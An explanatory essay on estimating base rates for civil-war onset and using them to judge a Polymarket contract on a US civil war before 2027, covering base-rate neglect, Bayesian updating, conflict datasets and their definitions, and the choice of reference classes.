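# Base rates for civil war and their use in judging prediction markets on political violence

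## Base rates, event contracts and the question of civil war

"US civil war before 2027?" is a question on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on the outcomes of real events. A Yes share pays one dollar if the United States enters a state of civil war by the end of 2026, and nothing otherwise. A No share pays one dollar if it does not. Traders and journalists commonly read the price of a Yes share as a probability. In March 2026, Yes stood at 8 cents, according to PolyPulse's *US civil war before 2027?*, a page that tracks the contract. The usual reading of that price was an 8% chance of civil war in the remaining 294 days.

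Forecasters usually judge whether 8% is high or low by comparing it with a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Here that means how often civil wars have begun in countries and periods comparable to the United States in 2026. Scholars have counted civil wars for decades, usually defining them as organised armed fighting between a state and an internal group that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. Their counts give a starting number that does not depend on recent news. Turning these counts into a figure that can fairly be compared with a market price takes several steps, and it is easy to make a mistake at each one.

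### The contract and its price

Polymarket's rules for the question, reproduced by the trade tracker Struct, set no minimum death toll. The contract resolves Yes only if there is "a wide consensus of credible reporting" that the country is in a civil war, and metaphorical uses of the phrase do not count. By June 2026, 402 traders had exchanged about $146,000 on it, a small sum for a political question. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), counted 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. Political markets made up 4% of the number and 36% of the volume, an average of a little over $1.1 million each, though a few enormous election markets raise that average.

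Regulators call a share like this an event contract, a tradable contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price can be read as a probability because traders compare it with the payout they expect. Someone who thinks the chance of a civil war is 10% expects a Yes share to return 10 cents on average, so 8 cents looks like a good price to buy at. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% would rather sell at 8 cents, or buy No at 92 cents. Their trades push the price in opposite directions until it settles between their estimates.

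Polymarket's guide tells users that the price "directly represents the market's belief". The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) is more careful, describing it as the general view that a 60-cent contract implies a 60% chance in a liquid market, meaning one with enough standing offers that one modest order does not shift the price. The displayed figure may also be a price at which nobody can trade. If the best offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, Polymarket shows the midpoint, 37. When the gap is wider than ten cents, it shows the last trade instead.

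Platforms that give probabilities for such questions differ in what their users stake. Users bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and play money on Manifold. Kalshi is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and sport reportedly makes up more than 85% of its trading. Registered exchanges handled more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into one community forecast and scores each user after the outcome.

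Civil war is an awkward subject for regulated exchanges because a 2011 CFTC rule, on its face, bars them from listing contracts that involve war. In June 2026 the agency proposed judging contracts case by case, but said that those on war, terrorism and assassination were "highly likely" to fail the test. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reported that the agency approved a 90-day review process for such contracts in early December. Most platforms had already avoided direct wagers on war, but Bloomberg's *Polymarket's War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026) identified Polymarket as the exception.

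The wording also varies between platforms. Manifold's *Will a U.S. Civil War occur before January 1st, 2027?* has the same deadline as the Polymarket question, but requires sustained fighting between organised factions with at least 500 casualties, including injuries. It stood at 13% in February 2026. Some of the gap between 13% and Polymarket's price may come from the lower threshold rather than from disagreement about the risk of conflict.

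### Base rates and the outside view

People are bad at using base rates even when they are given the numbers. The classic evidence is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, competent and rather cold young man with a taste for science-fiction puns, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. Another group ranked the same fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and a third estimated what share of students each field enrolled. The likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97) and correlated negatively with the enrolment estimates (−0.65). More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, though the third group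 had estimated that those fields had about three times as many students. They made these predictions even though the sketch supposedly came from projective personality tests, which they expected to give correct predictions only 23% of the time.

In a follow-up experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate outright. They told 85 people that a set of descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then judged the same five descriptions. On average, the first group put the probability that the person was an engineer at 50% and the second put it at 55%, a far smaller gap than the difference in the mix called for. One description, of a married and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, and both groups put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%. When they had no description at all,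 they correctly answered 30% and 70%.

This habit is called base-rate neglect. The Dick result matters most for political forecasting because worthless information made people ignore the one number they had. An alarming but vague article about the state of America could do the same to a reader who knew that civil wars are rare.

Gigerenzer (1991), a psychologist and the best-known critic of this research programme, disputed that the subjects had made an error. He argued, among other things, that a single case has no probability on the frequentist view, so the subjects had no correct answer to miss. A US civil war in 2026 is a single case of this kind. The objection seems weaker against a trader, who must name a price whichever view of probability is right. Over hundreds of contracts, anyone can check whether those the trader priced at 8% paid out about 8% of the time. Forecasters call that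 agreement calibration.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned the finding into advice in *Intuitive Prediction*, a later report for the US military's research agency. They separated singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting a novel's sales, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales figures of past novels are distributional. An "internal approach" works from the details of the case, while an "external approach" starts from what usually happens in cases like it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) drew the same contrast in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* and traced over-optimistic forecasts to an "inside view". Forecasters now call the two approaches the inside and the outside view.

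For the Polymarket question, the inside view starts from the polarisation, armed groups, speeches and quarrels between Washington and the states, while the outside view starts from a count of past cases.

Choosing the reference class, the group of past cases, involves a trade-off. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the broadest class gives the steadiest estimate but may include cases too unlike the one being forecast, while a narrow class may be so small that the next case falls outside the range of the cases in it. For a civil-war forecaster, every country since 1945 is a broad class, and rich, old democracies with nuclear weapons are a very narrow one.

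Their main example of the inside view going wrong was planning. People underestimate how long a project will take because they picture the plan working, when it could fail in many ways that are each unlikely. The same reasoning applies to civil war, where estimates can be too high or too low. Any particular story of how a war would start (an election dispute, then a split in the army, then months of organised fighting) needs several things to happen in a row, and a vivid account makes the whole sequence seem more likely than it is. But a war could start in many ways, and someone who rejects each in turn may put the total probability too low. A count of past wars avoids both problems, since it includes wars that began in ways nobody had imagined.

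Kahneman and Tversky promised only that the outside view would give "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions". Decades later, Kahneman made a similarly modest claim in McKinsey Quarterly, writing that with a well-chosen reference class it shows "where the ballpark is". One such forecast, about a project of his own, proved strikingly accurate, but he attributed that to luck.

### Adding evidence to a base rate

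In a made-up sample of 1,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), a civil war began in 5. A warning sign, such as armed groups drilling openly in several cities, appeared in 4 of those 5 and in 159 of the other 995, about 16%. War therefore followed in only 4 of the 163 country-years with the sign, or about 2.5%. Somebody who learns that the sign came before four civil wars out of five may mistakenly put the danger at 80%. The sign was informative, since war was roughly five times as likely when it appeared, but the base rate was only 0.5%.

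Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. In the example, the prior odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 16%, or 5. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 5 to 199, a probability of about 2.5%.

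The description of Dick fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so people should have answered 30% or 70%, depending on the base rate they were given. The same rule explains how Kahneman and Tversky could tell that their subjects were wrong without knowing the likelihood ratio of any description. Whatever that ratio is, raising the number of engineers from 30 to 70 out of 100 should multiply the odds that the person is an engineer by 5.44.

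The rule can also be used to work out how strong the evidence must be to justify a given price. A Yes price of 8% corresponds to odds of 8 to 92. A trader who starts from the invented odds of 1 to 199 would need a likelihood ratio of about 17 to reach that price, which means the year's evidence would have to be about 17 times as common before civil wars as in other years. Debating that ratio is much more useful than debating whether the country feels close to civil war.

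A base rate is different from a prior, although forecasters usually use it as one. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a prior is whatever someone believed before the latest evidence came in, and that the latest evidence may be distributional data, such as a base rate.

### Where a forecast starts

Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts*, written in August for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), that having money at stake does not by itself give a forecaster a sensible prior. Rao grants that prediction markets are appealing because a trader loses money on a bad claim, whereas a pundit can call war "likely" and later deny having meant anything in particular. But Rao thinks this discipline helps little if the forecast starts from bad information. Doctors, for example, ask how often patients of similar age, history and symptoms turn out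 to have a disease, rather than diagnosing it from a patient's pallor alone.

A market can price in the base rate even if some traders don't know it, so long as those who do bring enough money to correct the rest. This defense of markets is reasonable when there is plenty of money on both sides, but weaker for a contract with a few hundred traders, on which PolyPulse found only $7,900 of available liquidity in March.

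Rao, writing about wars between states, criticizes the most obvious base rate, which is how often any two countries fight in a given year. Most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about, so this rate is close to zero, and a forecaster who starts from it will dismiss nearly every warning as alarmist. Rao instead counts only pairs already in a crisis, using a dataset that includes a case only if leaders perceive a serious threat, a short time to respond and a real possibility of military hostilities. Of the crises since 1945, 17% became full-scale wars.

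Applying the idea to civil war by comparing the United States only with "countries in crisis" requires an equally firm rule for which countries qualify, set before looking at the American case. Otherwise the forecast depends mostly on the decision to call the United States a country in crisis.

People can make two opposite errors with base rates. They can overreact to vivid news, such as a shocking killing or a famous person's warning, and assign war a high probability without considering how often such events lead to it. They can also treat a low base rate as proof of safety and dismiss signs that should change their estimate. The Living Library recounts an example of the second error from civil-war forecasting. In 2011 the Peace Research Institute Oslo published conflict forecasts from a single model for the whole world up to 2050, which put the chance of violence in Syria below 0.05%.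 The Syrian civil war broke out that March and caught humanitarian organisations unprepared.

A model that gives tiny chances to a great many countries will occasionally miss, so one miss is not enough to reject it. The miss is still evidence against the model, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Compared with a forecaster who had given Syria 5%, the Oslo model assigned the outcome a probability at least a hundred times lower, so the odds between the two should shift toward that forecaster by at least that factor. Whether to discard the model then depends on its forecasts for all the other countries.

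## How civil wars are defined and how often they begin

The base rate for civil war is the number of wars that began divided by the number of country-years in which one could have begun. Both numbers depend on rules about how much killing, and by whom, makes a civil war, and how long a lull must last before renewed fighting counts as a new war. Scholars have reasonably chosen different rules, and some of their counts are twice as high as others.

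### What counts as a civil war

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden publishes probably the most widely used counts of armed conflicts. It builds its main dataset with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over a government or a territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a state's government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in the year is a war. Rebels count only if they have announced a name for their group and are using force to influence the outcome of the dispute.

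Uppsala applies the 25-death threshold separately to each pairing of a government and a rebel group. Two groups whose clashes with the government cause 20 deaths each therefore do not make a conflict, but one group whose clashes cause 25 does. Uppsala also counts deaths by calendar year, so 30 deaths between June and September are enough, but 30 between November and February may not be, because neither year may reach 25. A single event can meet the threshold, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did in 1998.

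The 1,000-death threshold comes from the Correlates of War project, an American effort to list all wars since 1816. For a civil war, the project's founders required military action inside a state's own territory, active participation by the national government, and effective resistance by both sides. Resistance counted as effective if the stronger side suffered at least 5% of the weaker side's casualties, a rule meant to exclude massacres. Many later lists borrow from this one, and *What Is Civil War?* (Sambanis, 2004) compares it with about ten others.

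It is hard to tell whether the Correlates of War project requires 1,000 deaths a year or 1,000 in total. Sambanis traced at least three changes to the rules and concluded that the project had dropped the annual requirement for civil wars. While he was finishing his article, one of the project's researchers wrote to him that it had never dropped the requirement and that poor editing had given the wrong impression. The choice matters because either rule can miscount wars. If only the total matters, a terrorist campaign that kills 25 people a year would count as a civil war after 40 years. With an annual threshold, one long war can be counted as several, because it "ends" whenever deaths fall below 1,000 in a year.

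As a compromise, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003) required 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 deaths on each side. Sambanis pointed out that a conflict with 900 deaths in nine years fails this test while one with 1,000 deaths in ten years passes. The paper's list omits the Basque conflict in Spain and France because its death toll of 836 was too low, according to Stanford University.

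Sambanis then proposed another definition, which dates a war's start more carefully and requires that the fighting continue. The main definitions compare as follows.

| List | Deaths needed | Who must be fighting | Losses on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala/PRIO, armed conflict | 25 in a calendar year | A government and a named, organised group | No separate minimum |
| Uppsala/PRIO, war | 1,000 in a calendar year | The same | No separate minimum |
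| Correlates of War | 1,000, with some doubt about whether yearly or in total | The national government and an opponent able to resist | Stronger side suffers at least 5% of the weaker side's casualties |
| Fearon and Laitin | 1,000 in total, averaging 100 a year | Agents of a state, or claimants to one, and an organised non-state group | At least 100 on each side |
| Sambanis | 500 in the first year, or 1,000 within the next three | The government and organised rebels with public political aims and local recruits | At least 100 on the stronger side |

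All of these lists require a government, or a party claiming to be one, to fight an organised opponent that fights back. A year of riots, lone gunmen and battles between rival militias could therefore kill more than 1,000 Americans without putting the United States on any of them. Uppsala puts such violence in separate categories. In *Conflict trends*, PRIO's yearly overview of the Uppsala data, Rustad (2026) counted 75 "non-state" conflicts in 2025, with about 14,500 deaths. Fights between Mexican drug cartels belong in this category. Killings of civilians are classed as "one-sided violence", which is where Rustad put the deaths that followed Tanzania's election.

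Argentina in the 1970s shows how differently researchers can apply definitions of civil war. Left-wing guerrillas fought the state for several years, and after a coup in 1976 the new regime killed an estimated 9,000 to 30,000 people. Fearon and Laitin recorded a civil war from 1973 to 1977. The Uppsala team recorded a war in 1975 and possibly in the next two years, and the Correlates of War project recorded none. Sambanis found official figures of only 492 deaths from guerrilla attacks between 1969 and 1980, so most of the killing was one-sided.

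Only a minority of cases are this close to the death threshold. Of the 145 civil wars that Sambanis counted between 1945 and 1999, half killed 19,000 people or more, and only 11 killed fewer than 1,500. The lists disagree more about when wars began and ended. For 1960 to 1993, the Uppsala team's war starts had correlations of only 0.42 and 0.46 with those in the two versions of the Correlates of War list, compared with 0.62 and 0.69 for years spent at war. A base rate for the start of wars therefore depends on the less reliable part of the data.

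A fixed death toll is also easier to reach in a large country. Sambanis gave the example of Cyprus, which had 578,000 people when fighting broke out in 1963. Most lists omit the conflict because it killed only around 1,000 people, but the same intensity in a country of 100 million would have killed well over 100,000. In the United States, 1,000 deaths would be about three per million people, so a conflict could meet the scholarly threshold while leaving most of the country untouched. Sambanis suspected that the fixed threshold is one reason population predicts civil war so reliably.

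### From a list of wars to an annual rate

To turn a list into a rate, researchers build a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year, and mark the rows in which a war began. The start of a new civil war is called an onset. Fearon and Laitin covered the 161 countries that had at least half a million people in 1990, for the years 1945 to 1999. Many of these countries became independent partway through, so the panel has 6,610 rows rather than 161 × 55. They found 127 onsets:

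127 ÷ 6,610 = 0.0192, or 1.92 per 100 country-years

On average, the probability that a new civil war would begin in a country in any given year was about 1 in 52. If civil wars begin roughly at random, chance alone could have raised or lowered the total number of new wars by about 22, so the data are compatible with an underlying rate of 1.6% to 2.3% a year.

The number changed before the article was published. An August 2002 draft by Fearon and Laitin had 122 wars and a rate of 1.85. Most of the difference came from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where the count rose from 9 to 13. The published list includes four outbreaks in the Soviet Union in 1946, in the Baltics and Ukraine.

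Thirteen of the 127 were wars against colonial rule, which Fearon and Laitin assigned to the empires, including six to France in the 1950s. They argued that dropping these wars would be like dropping Chechnya from Russia's record if the Chechens won independence. Sambanis prefers to leave them out, since colonial subjects lived under a different form of government from citizens in Paris or London and often had no peaceful way to press their demands. Sambanis seems to have the better case when the question is about a present-day country. Without the colonial wars, there are 114 onsets and the rate is 1.72%.

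Uppsala's figures are harder to convert into an onset rate because its yearly announcements give the number of active conflicts, including those that began decades earlier. The researchers release onsets separately as data files. Two older sources allow a rough calculation at the 25-death threshold. The Wikipedia article *Political violence* gives 221 internal armed conflicts from 1946 to 2019, which appears to be Uppsala's count, and peacesciencer's *UCDP Onset Data (v. 19.1)*, documentation for a statistics package, lists 10,142 country-years. Dividing the conflicts by the country-years gives about 2.2% per country per year. The two sources may not cover exactly the same years, and the 221 seems to include each conflict only once, even if it stopped and restarted.

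The regressions in *What Is Civil War?* provide a better comparison between the two thresholds. Sambanis ran the same model for 1960 to 1993 on the Uppsala team's wars and on all its armed conflicts. The tables omit the number of onsets, but it can be calculated from each model's reported fit, because the fit of a model with no explanatory variables depends only on how often the event happens. This gives 73 onsets of war and 140 of armed conflict in 4,179 country-years, or annual rates of 1.75% and 3.35% per country. These are probably slight underestimates, because the regressions leave out country-years with missing data. The full list has 83 wars for the period.

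Lowering the threshold from 1,000 deaths to 25 roughly doubled the rate of new conflicts. The increase was much smaller than the fortyfold change in the threshold because even small armed conflicts usually require an organised group willing to fight a government, and such groups are uncommon.

### Onset and prevalence

Prevalence, the share of countries at war at a given time, is much higher than the onset rate because it includes wars that began in earlier years. Fearon and Laitin counted 25 civil wars under way in 1999, affecting about one country in six. In an average year, a war began in one country in 52.

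Civil wars last a long time, so unfinished ones accumulated. From 1945 to 1999, 2.31 civil wars began each year on average and about 1.85 ended. The difference of a little under half a war a year added up to the 25 wars still going in 1999. Fearon and Laitin used these figures to correct the common belief that the end of the Cold War had caused a surge in civil wars. The number of outbreaks per year showed no significant trend, and the number of ongoing wars had already reached its 1999 level by the mid-1980s.

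When the number of wars is fairly stable, prevalence is roughly the onset rate multiplied by the average length of a war. The data fit this well. For 1960 to 1993, Sambanis counted 79 war starts and 663 country-years of war on Fearon and Laitin's list, or about 8.4 years of war per start. Multiplying 8.4 by the onset rate of 1.92% gives a prevalence of 16%, which is close to one in six.

The median civil war lasted about six years, but the wars in progress in 1999 had been going for about 15 years on average. Long wars are overrepresented in the second figure because they are more likely than short ones to be under way on any given date. For the same reason, most news about civil wars comes from old ones, which makes new civil wars seem more common than they are.

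A forecaster who uses the share of countries at war as the chance that a war will begin therefore overestimates that chance by a factor of eight or nine. This mistake can reverse the conclusion about the Polymarket question. A price of 8 cents is low compared with one in six but high compared with one in 52, even before any adjustment for the United States.

The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK, 2026) counted 28 wars in 2025 on its own scale of intensity, and 23 of them had been wars the year before. Of the five new wars, two were between states (Cambodia against Thailand, and Iran against Israel) and three were internal, in Pakistan, South Sudan and Syria. Three new internal wars in roughly 195 countries is a rate of 1.5%, near the historical rate. All three countries had already seen years of internal fighting.

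### The trend since 1946

News coverage in 2026 has focused on record levels of armed conflict. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 armed conflicts involving a state in 2025, more than in any year since the series began in 1946. *Political violence* lists 40 such conflicts in 2014 and 54 in 2019. Thirteen of the conflicts in 2025 were wars, the most since 1992. Rustad calculated that there were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

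For someone estimating the chance of a new civil war, these records are less alarming than they sound. Eight of the 65 conflicts in 2025 were between states, and OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) confirms that the other 57 were all governments fighting rebels at home. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025), reporting Uppsala's data a year earlier, counted 59 conflicts in 2023 and 61 in 2024. Two of the 2023 conflicts and four of the 2024 conflicts were between states, which leaves 57 internal conflicts in each year. On these figures, the whole increase since 2023 came from fighting between states.

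Uppsala revises its figures for earlier years. Rustad describes the 2025 total of 65 as six more than Uppsala had ever recorded before, so the 2024 total must since have come down to 59 or fewer, and internal conflicts may have risen slightly in 2025. Rustad (2025), in *Conflict Trends*, reported 36 countries in conflict in 2024, but the 2026 edition reports 35 for 2025 as an increase, so the 2024 country count must also have come down. A year-to-year change of two or three is within the range of these revisions.

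Much of the longer rise in the number of conflicts has taken place in countries that already had one. Of the 35 countries with a conflict in 2025, 19 had more than one, and Myanmar had five civil conflicts at once. Rustad notes that the gap between the number of conflicts and the number of countries that have them has widened over the past decade. A sixth rebellion in Myanmar would raise the world total, but it would be weak evidence about the risk in a country that has none.

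The onset rate has not followed the totals. Fearon and Laitin found 4.6 onsets per 100 country-years in the late 1940s, 2.2 in the 1950s and 2.0 in the 1990s. More wars began in the 1990s than in any other decade they covered (31), but by then there were many more countries where a war could start. Their series ends in 1999, and we cannot tell from the totals since then alone whether more conflicts are beginning or fewer are ending.

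### Restarts, overlapping wars and the range of rates

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl describe two choices researchers must make when listing civil wars: whether a war belongs to a particular pair of enemies or to the country as a whole, and what separates a continuing war from a new one. For years, users of the Uppsala/PRIO data had to settle this themselves. PRIO's *Onset and Duration of Intrastate Conflict* introduced a standard rule and acknowledged that the lack of one had caused "unnecessary confusion".

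Uppsala now offers three versions. Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz (2024), in *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook*, explain how they differ:

- At the level of the conflict, researchers compare each conflict only with its own past. A country can have several onsets in one year, even with another conflict already under way.
- At the level of the country, they compare it with all the internal conflict the country has had. A country already in conflict cannot have an onset.
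- In a mixed version, a new conflict always counts, but an old one counts as restarting only if the whole country has been quiet.

Users also choose how many peaceful years, from one to twenty, must pass before renewed fighting counts as a new onset. If rebels return after four peaceful years, their return counts as an onset when the user requires more than three such years, but not when the user requires more than five.

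Counts for a single country can differ widely between datasets. For Cambodia, the 1994 Correlates of War list has two civil wars (1970 to 1975 and 1979 to 1991), while the Uppsala team's data have four starts (1967, 1970, 1978 and 1989). Fearon and Laitin count a new war when a main party drops out and the fighting goes on, as in Somalia after 1991. They also count separate wars when rebel groups with different aims fight the same government on different fronts. Their list has six onsets each for Indonesia and Russia (with the Soviet Union).

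Sambanis compared nine lists of civil wars for 1960 to 1993, which contain between 58 and 116 war starts. The list with 116 starts uses a threshold of only 200 deaths. The Uppsala list, which applies its threshold annually, has 83 starts but only 330 country-years of war, while the list with 58 starts has 505. If Fearon and Laitin's 79 starts correspond to their long-run rate of 1.92% a year, the nine lists imply rates of about 1.4% to 2.8%. Most rates calculated from known country-years fall within this range.

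| Count | Period | Onsets | Country-years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin, all civil wars | 1945–1999 | 127 | 6,610 | 1.92% |
| The same, without colonial wars | 1945–1999 | 114 | 6,610 | 1.72% |
| Sambanis, every onset | 1945–1999 | 145 | 6,966 | 2.08% |
| Sambanis, only countries not already at war | 1945–1999 | 119 | 6,153 | 1.93% |
| Uppsala/PRIO wars | 1960–1993 | 73 | 4,179 | 1.75% |
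| Uppsala/PRIO armed conflicts | 1960–1993 | 140 | 4,179 | 3.35% |
| Uppsala armed conflicts, each counted once | 1946–2019 | 221 | about 10,100 | about 2.2% |

For a country at peace, the most suitable row is probably the one in which Sambanis excluded countries already at war. This removes 813 country-years with 26 onsets, a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.93% for the remaining country-years. Countries already fighting one civil war were more likely to start another, but there were too few of them to change the worldwide average much.

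## Which countries and periods to compare with

The worldwide rate of about 1.9% a year describes an average country at peace, and few people would call the United States average. It is one of the richest countries, has had the same constitution since 1789, and had a civil war that began in 1861. A forecaster could count wars in all countries, in rich countries, in rich democracies, or in the United States alone, and would get a different rate from each group even though the United States belongs to all of them.

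A single event can be classified in many ways, and its probability may change with the classification. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of a John Smith who was both a fifty-year-old Englishman and a consumptive, two groups that die at different rates. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects even people who define probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they must still decide which facts about the case should guide that belief.

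Britain's base rate for civil war since 1946 depends heavily on which territories and conflicts are counted. *United Kingdom*, a page from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), covers the conflict in Northern Ireland and six others in territories under British rule: Palestine, Malaya, North Borneo, Kenya, Cyprus and South Yemen. *Armed Conflicts 1946–2001*, an older list from UCDP and PRIO, puts only Malaya and Kenya above 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A forecaster who counts only wars of that size in the United Kingdom itself therefore finds none in 80 years. Including the colonies gives two, or 2.5% a year, and also lowering the threshold to 25 deaths gives seven, or nearly 9%.

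UCDP's *United States of America* reports no organised violence on US territory in 2025. However, UCDP classifies the fight between the US government and al-Qaida as an internal conflict that began with the attacks of 11 September 2001. It notes that, apart from that first day, all the fighting took place abroad, in countries such as Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. A computer count of onsets will therefore include an American one in 2001 unless someone reads the entries, and perhaps another in 2019, when the conflict resumed after a quiet year.

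### Five rates and their average

In October 2020, when newspapers were describing how a disputed election might end in chaos, the blog Applied Divinity Studies (2020) gave five base rates for the collapse of the American government, each meant to cover a four-year period.

| What the author counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections that led to secession | 1 ÷ 58 | 1.7% |
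| Countries with a civil war under way in April 2020 | 32 ÷ 195 | 16% |
| New sovereign states since 2000 | 6 ÷ 195 | 3% |
| Independence referendums since 1900 | 114 ÷ 195 ÷ 30 | 1.9% |
| American Revolution and Civil War, counting from 1732 | 2 ÷ 72 | 2.8% |
| Simple average | | 5.08% |

The author's final guess was lower than the average, at about 3% for every four years.

The 16% differs from the other figures because it is a prevalence, which would be the same for a period of four weeks as for four years. The comparable figure is the chance that a war begins within four years, about 7.5% at Fearon and Laitin's worldwide rate. Replacing the 16% with this figure lowers the average to 3.4%, and dropping the row lowers it to 2.35%.

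Of the other rows, the first and last both count the war of 1861, so it enters the average twice. New states and referendums are only loosely connected with civil war. Montenegro, for example, left its union with Serbia in 2006 after a vote. One commenter on the post objected that the new-states row assumes every country is equally likely to split. That row also seems to contain an arithmetic error, because 24 new states in twenty years is 4.8 every four years, not six, which makes the rate 2.5%.

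The author admitted much of this in the appendices. The referendum rate ranges from 1.1% to 4.1% depending on the start year, and the author saw no clear reason to prefer one. Averaging is arbitrary because anyone can give a statistic more weight by adding a near-copy of it. The post also groups secession, independence, civil war and revolution together, because a reader given odds of civil war would feel cheated if a coup came instead. This grouping is sensible for a citizen deciding how much to worry, but it makes the 3% a poor guide to a contract that pays only for civil war. According to the post, Metaculus users at the time put the chance of a second American civil war before July 2021 at 1%.

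Applied Divinity Studies argued that America's differences from other countries should adjust the base rate rather than replace it. The author tried one such adjustment with the Fragile States Index, which scores countries on factors such as corruption, political stability and inequality, and gives lower scores to more stable countries. Nine countries in the author's list had civil wars that began after 2006. Their 2006 scores ranged from 69 for Libya to 98 for the Central African Republic, while the United States scored 38 in 2020. The author suggested that the base rate for countries like the United States might be 0%. But the absence of civil wars in such countries over fourteen years does not prove that their risk is zero, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many countries were observed.

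### Two wars in 340 years

Using only American history avoids the question of which foreign countries to include. Campbell, a stormwater hydrologist, took this approach in *The Surprisingly Solid Mathematical Case of the Tin Foil Hat Gun Prepper* (2018), using the methods of hydrology. Hydrologists use rainfall records to estimate the chance that a place will flood in a given year, then calculate the chance over a longer period. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of staying dry through a 30-year mortgage, and so a 26% chance of flooding at least once.

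Campbell counted two nationwide attempts to overthrow the government, the American Revolution and the Civil War, in the 340 years from 1678, the average founding year of the colonies, to 2018. At that annual rate of 0.59%, an American has a 37% chance of living through at least one such revolt in an average lifetime.

The compounding is correct, but two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Campbell conceded that they were "not a great data pool". If the true rate were 0.07% a year, the probability of two or more revolts in 340 years would be 2.5%. If it were 2.1%, the probability of two or fewer would also be 2.5%. These two rates are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, so the lifetime risk could be anywhere from about 5% to over 80%.

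That range depends on a disputed count of events. In *Probability and Risk of a Second Civil War*, Safranski calls the choice of two events extremely conservative and would add Bacon's Rebellion, the Whiskey Rebellion and John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry, and possibly Aaron Burr's conspiracy, Nat Turner's revolt and the Nullification Crisis. Adding the first three would raise the rate to about 1.5% a year, and adding all six would raise it to about 2.4%. None of the six caused anywhere near 1,000 battle deaths, though, so a scholar of civil war would reject them all. A scholar who leaves out colonial wars would also reject the Revolution.

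Charles Cameron, commenting on Safranski's post, asked why the count should start where it does, and was suspicious of any timeline that begins just before or just after a spike. Bacon's Rebellion took place in 1676, two years before Campbell's starting date. Counting from 1789, when the present constitution took effect, gives one war in 237 years, or 0.42% a year, while counting from 1866 gives none in 160 years.

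Campbell also checked the result against other countries, guessing that 3% of the world's nations were in violent revolt at the time and concluding that 0.5% a year might be too low. This again confuses prevalence with the rate at which revolts begin. If revolts lasted six years on average, a rate of 0.5% a year would put about 3% of countries in revolt at any moment.

### Rich democracies since 1945

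The most natural comparison for the United States in 2026 is probably with rich, long-established democracies since the Second World War. One reason to group countries by wealth is that Fearon and Laitin found the richest fifth were "practically immune" to civil war, however ethnically mixed their populations. They attribute this immunity mainly to the strength of the state, since a rich government can usually pay for competent police, soldiers and officials, even in the countryside.

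About twenty countries have been rich democracies for almost all of the past 80 years, giving 1,600 country-years. A more generous list of 25 gives 2,000. Switching between those totals changes the rate of civil war by a quarter at most, but the rate can fall to zero depending on which of a handful of conflicts count as civil wars.

Northern Ireland is the hardest case to classify. More than 3,500 people died there over thirty years, according to The Irish Story's *The Northern Ireland Conflict 1968-1998*, but never as many as 1,000 in one year. *Armed Conflicts 1946–2001* never lists it as a war. It is a minor conflict there from 1971 to 1977 and an "intermediate" one from 1978, meaning that total deaths had passed 1,000 but deaths in any single year had not. Fearon and Laitin, who require only 1,000 deaths in total, counted two civil wars in "the West" apart from the colonial ones, almost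 certainly Greece and Northern Ireland. If only battle deaths count, even the total is open to argument. *List of Wars* cites estimates from 586 to 2,982.

Sambanis suggested adding a relative threshold of one death per thousand inhabitants to the fixed one. Northern Ireland had about 1.5 million people, so its death toll was more than twice the relative threshold. Measured against the population of the whole United Kingdom, the same toll was less than a tenth of that threshold.

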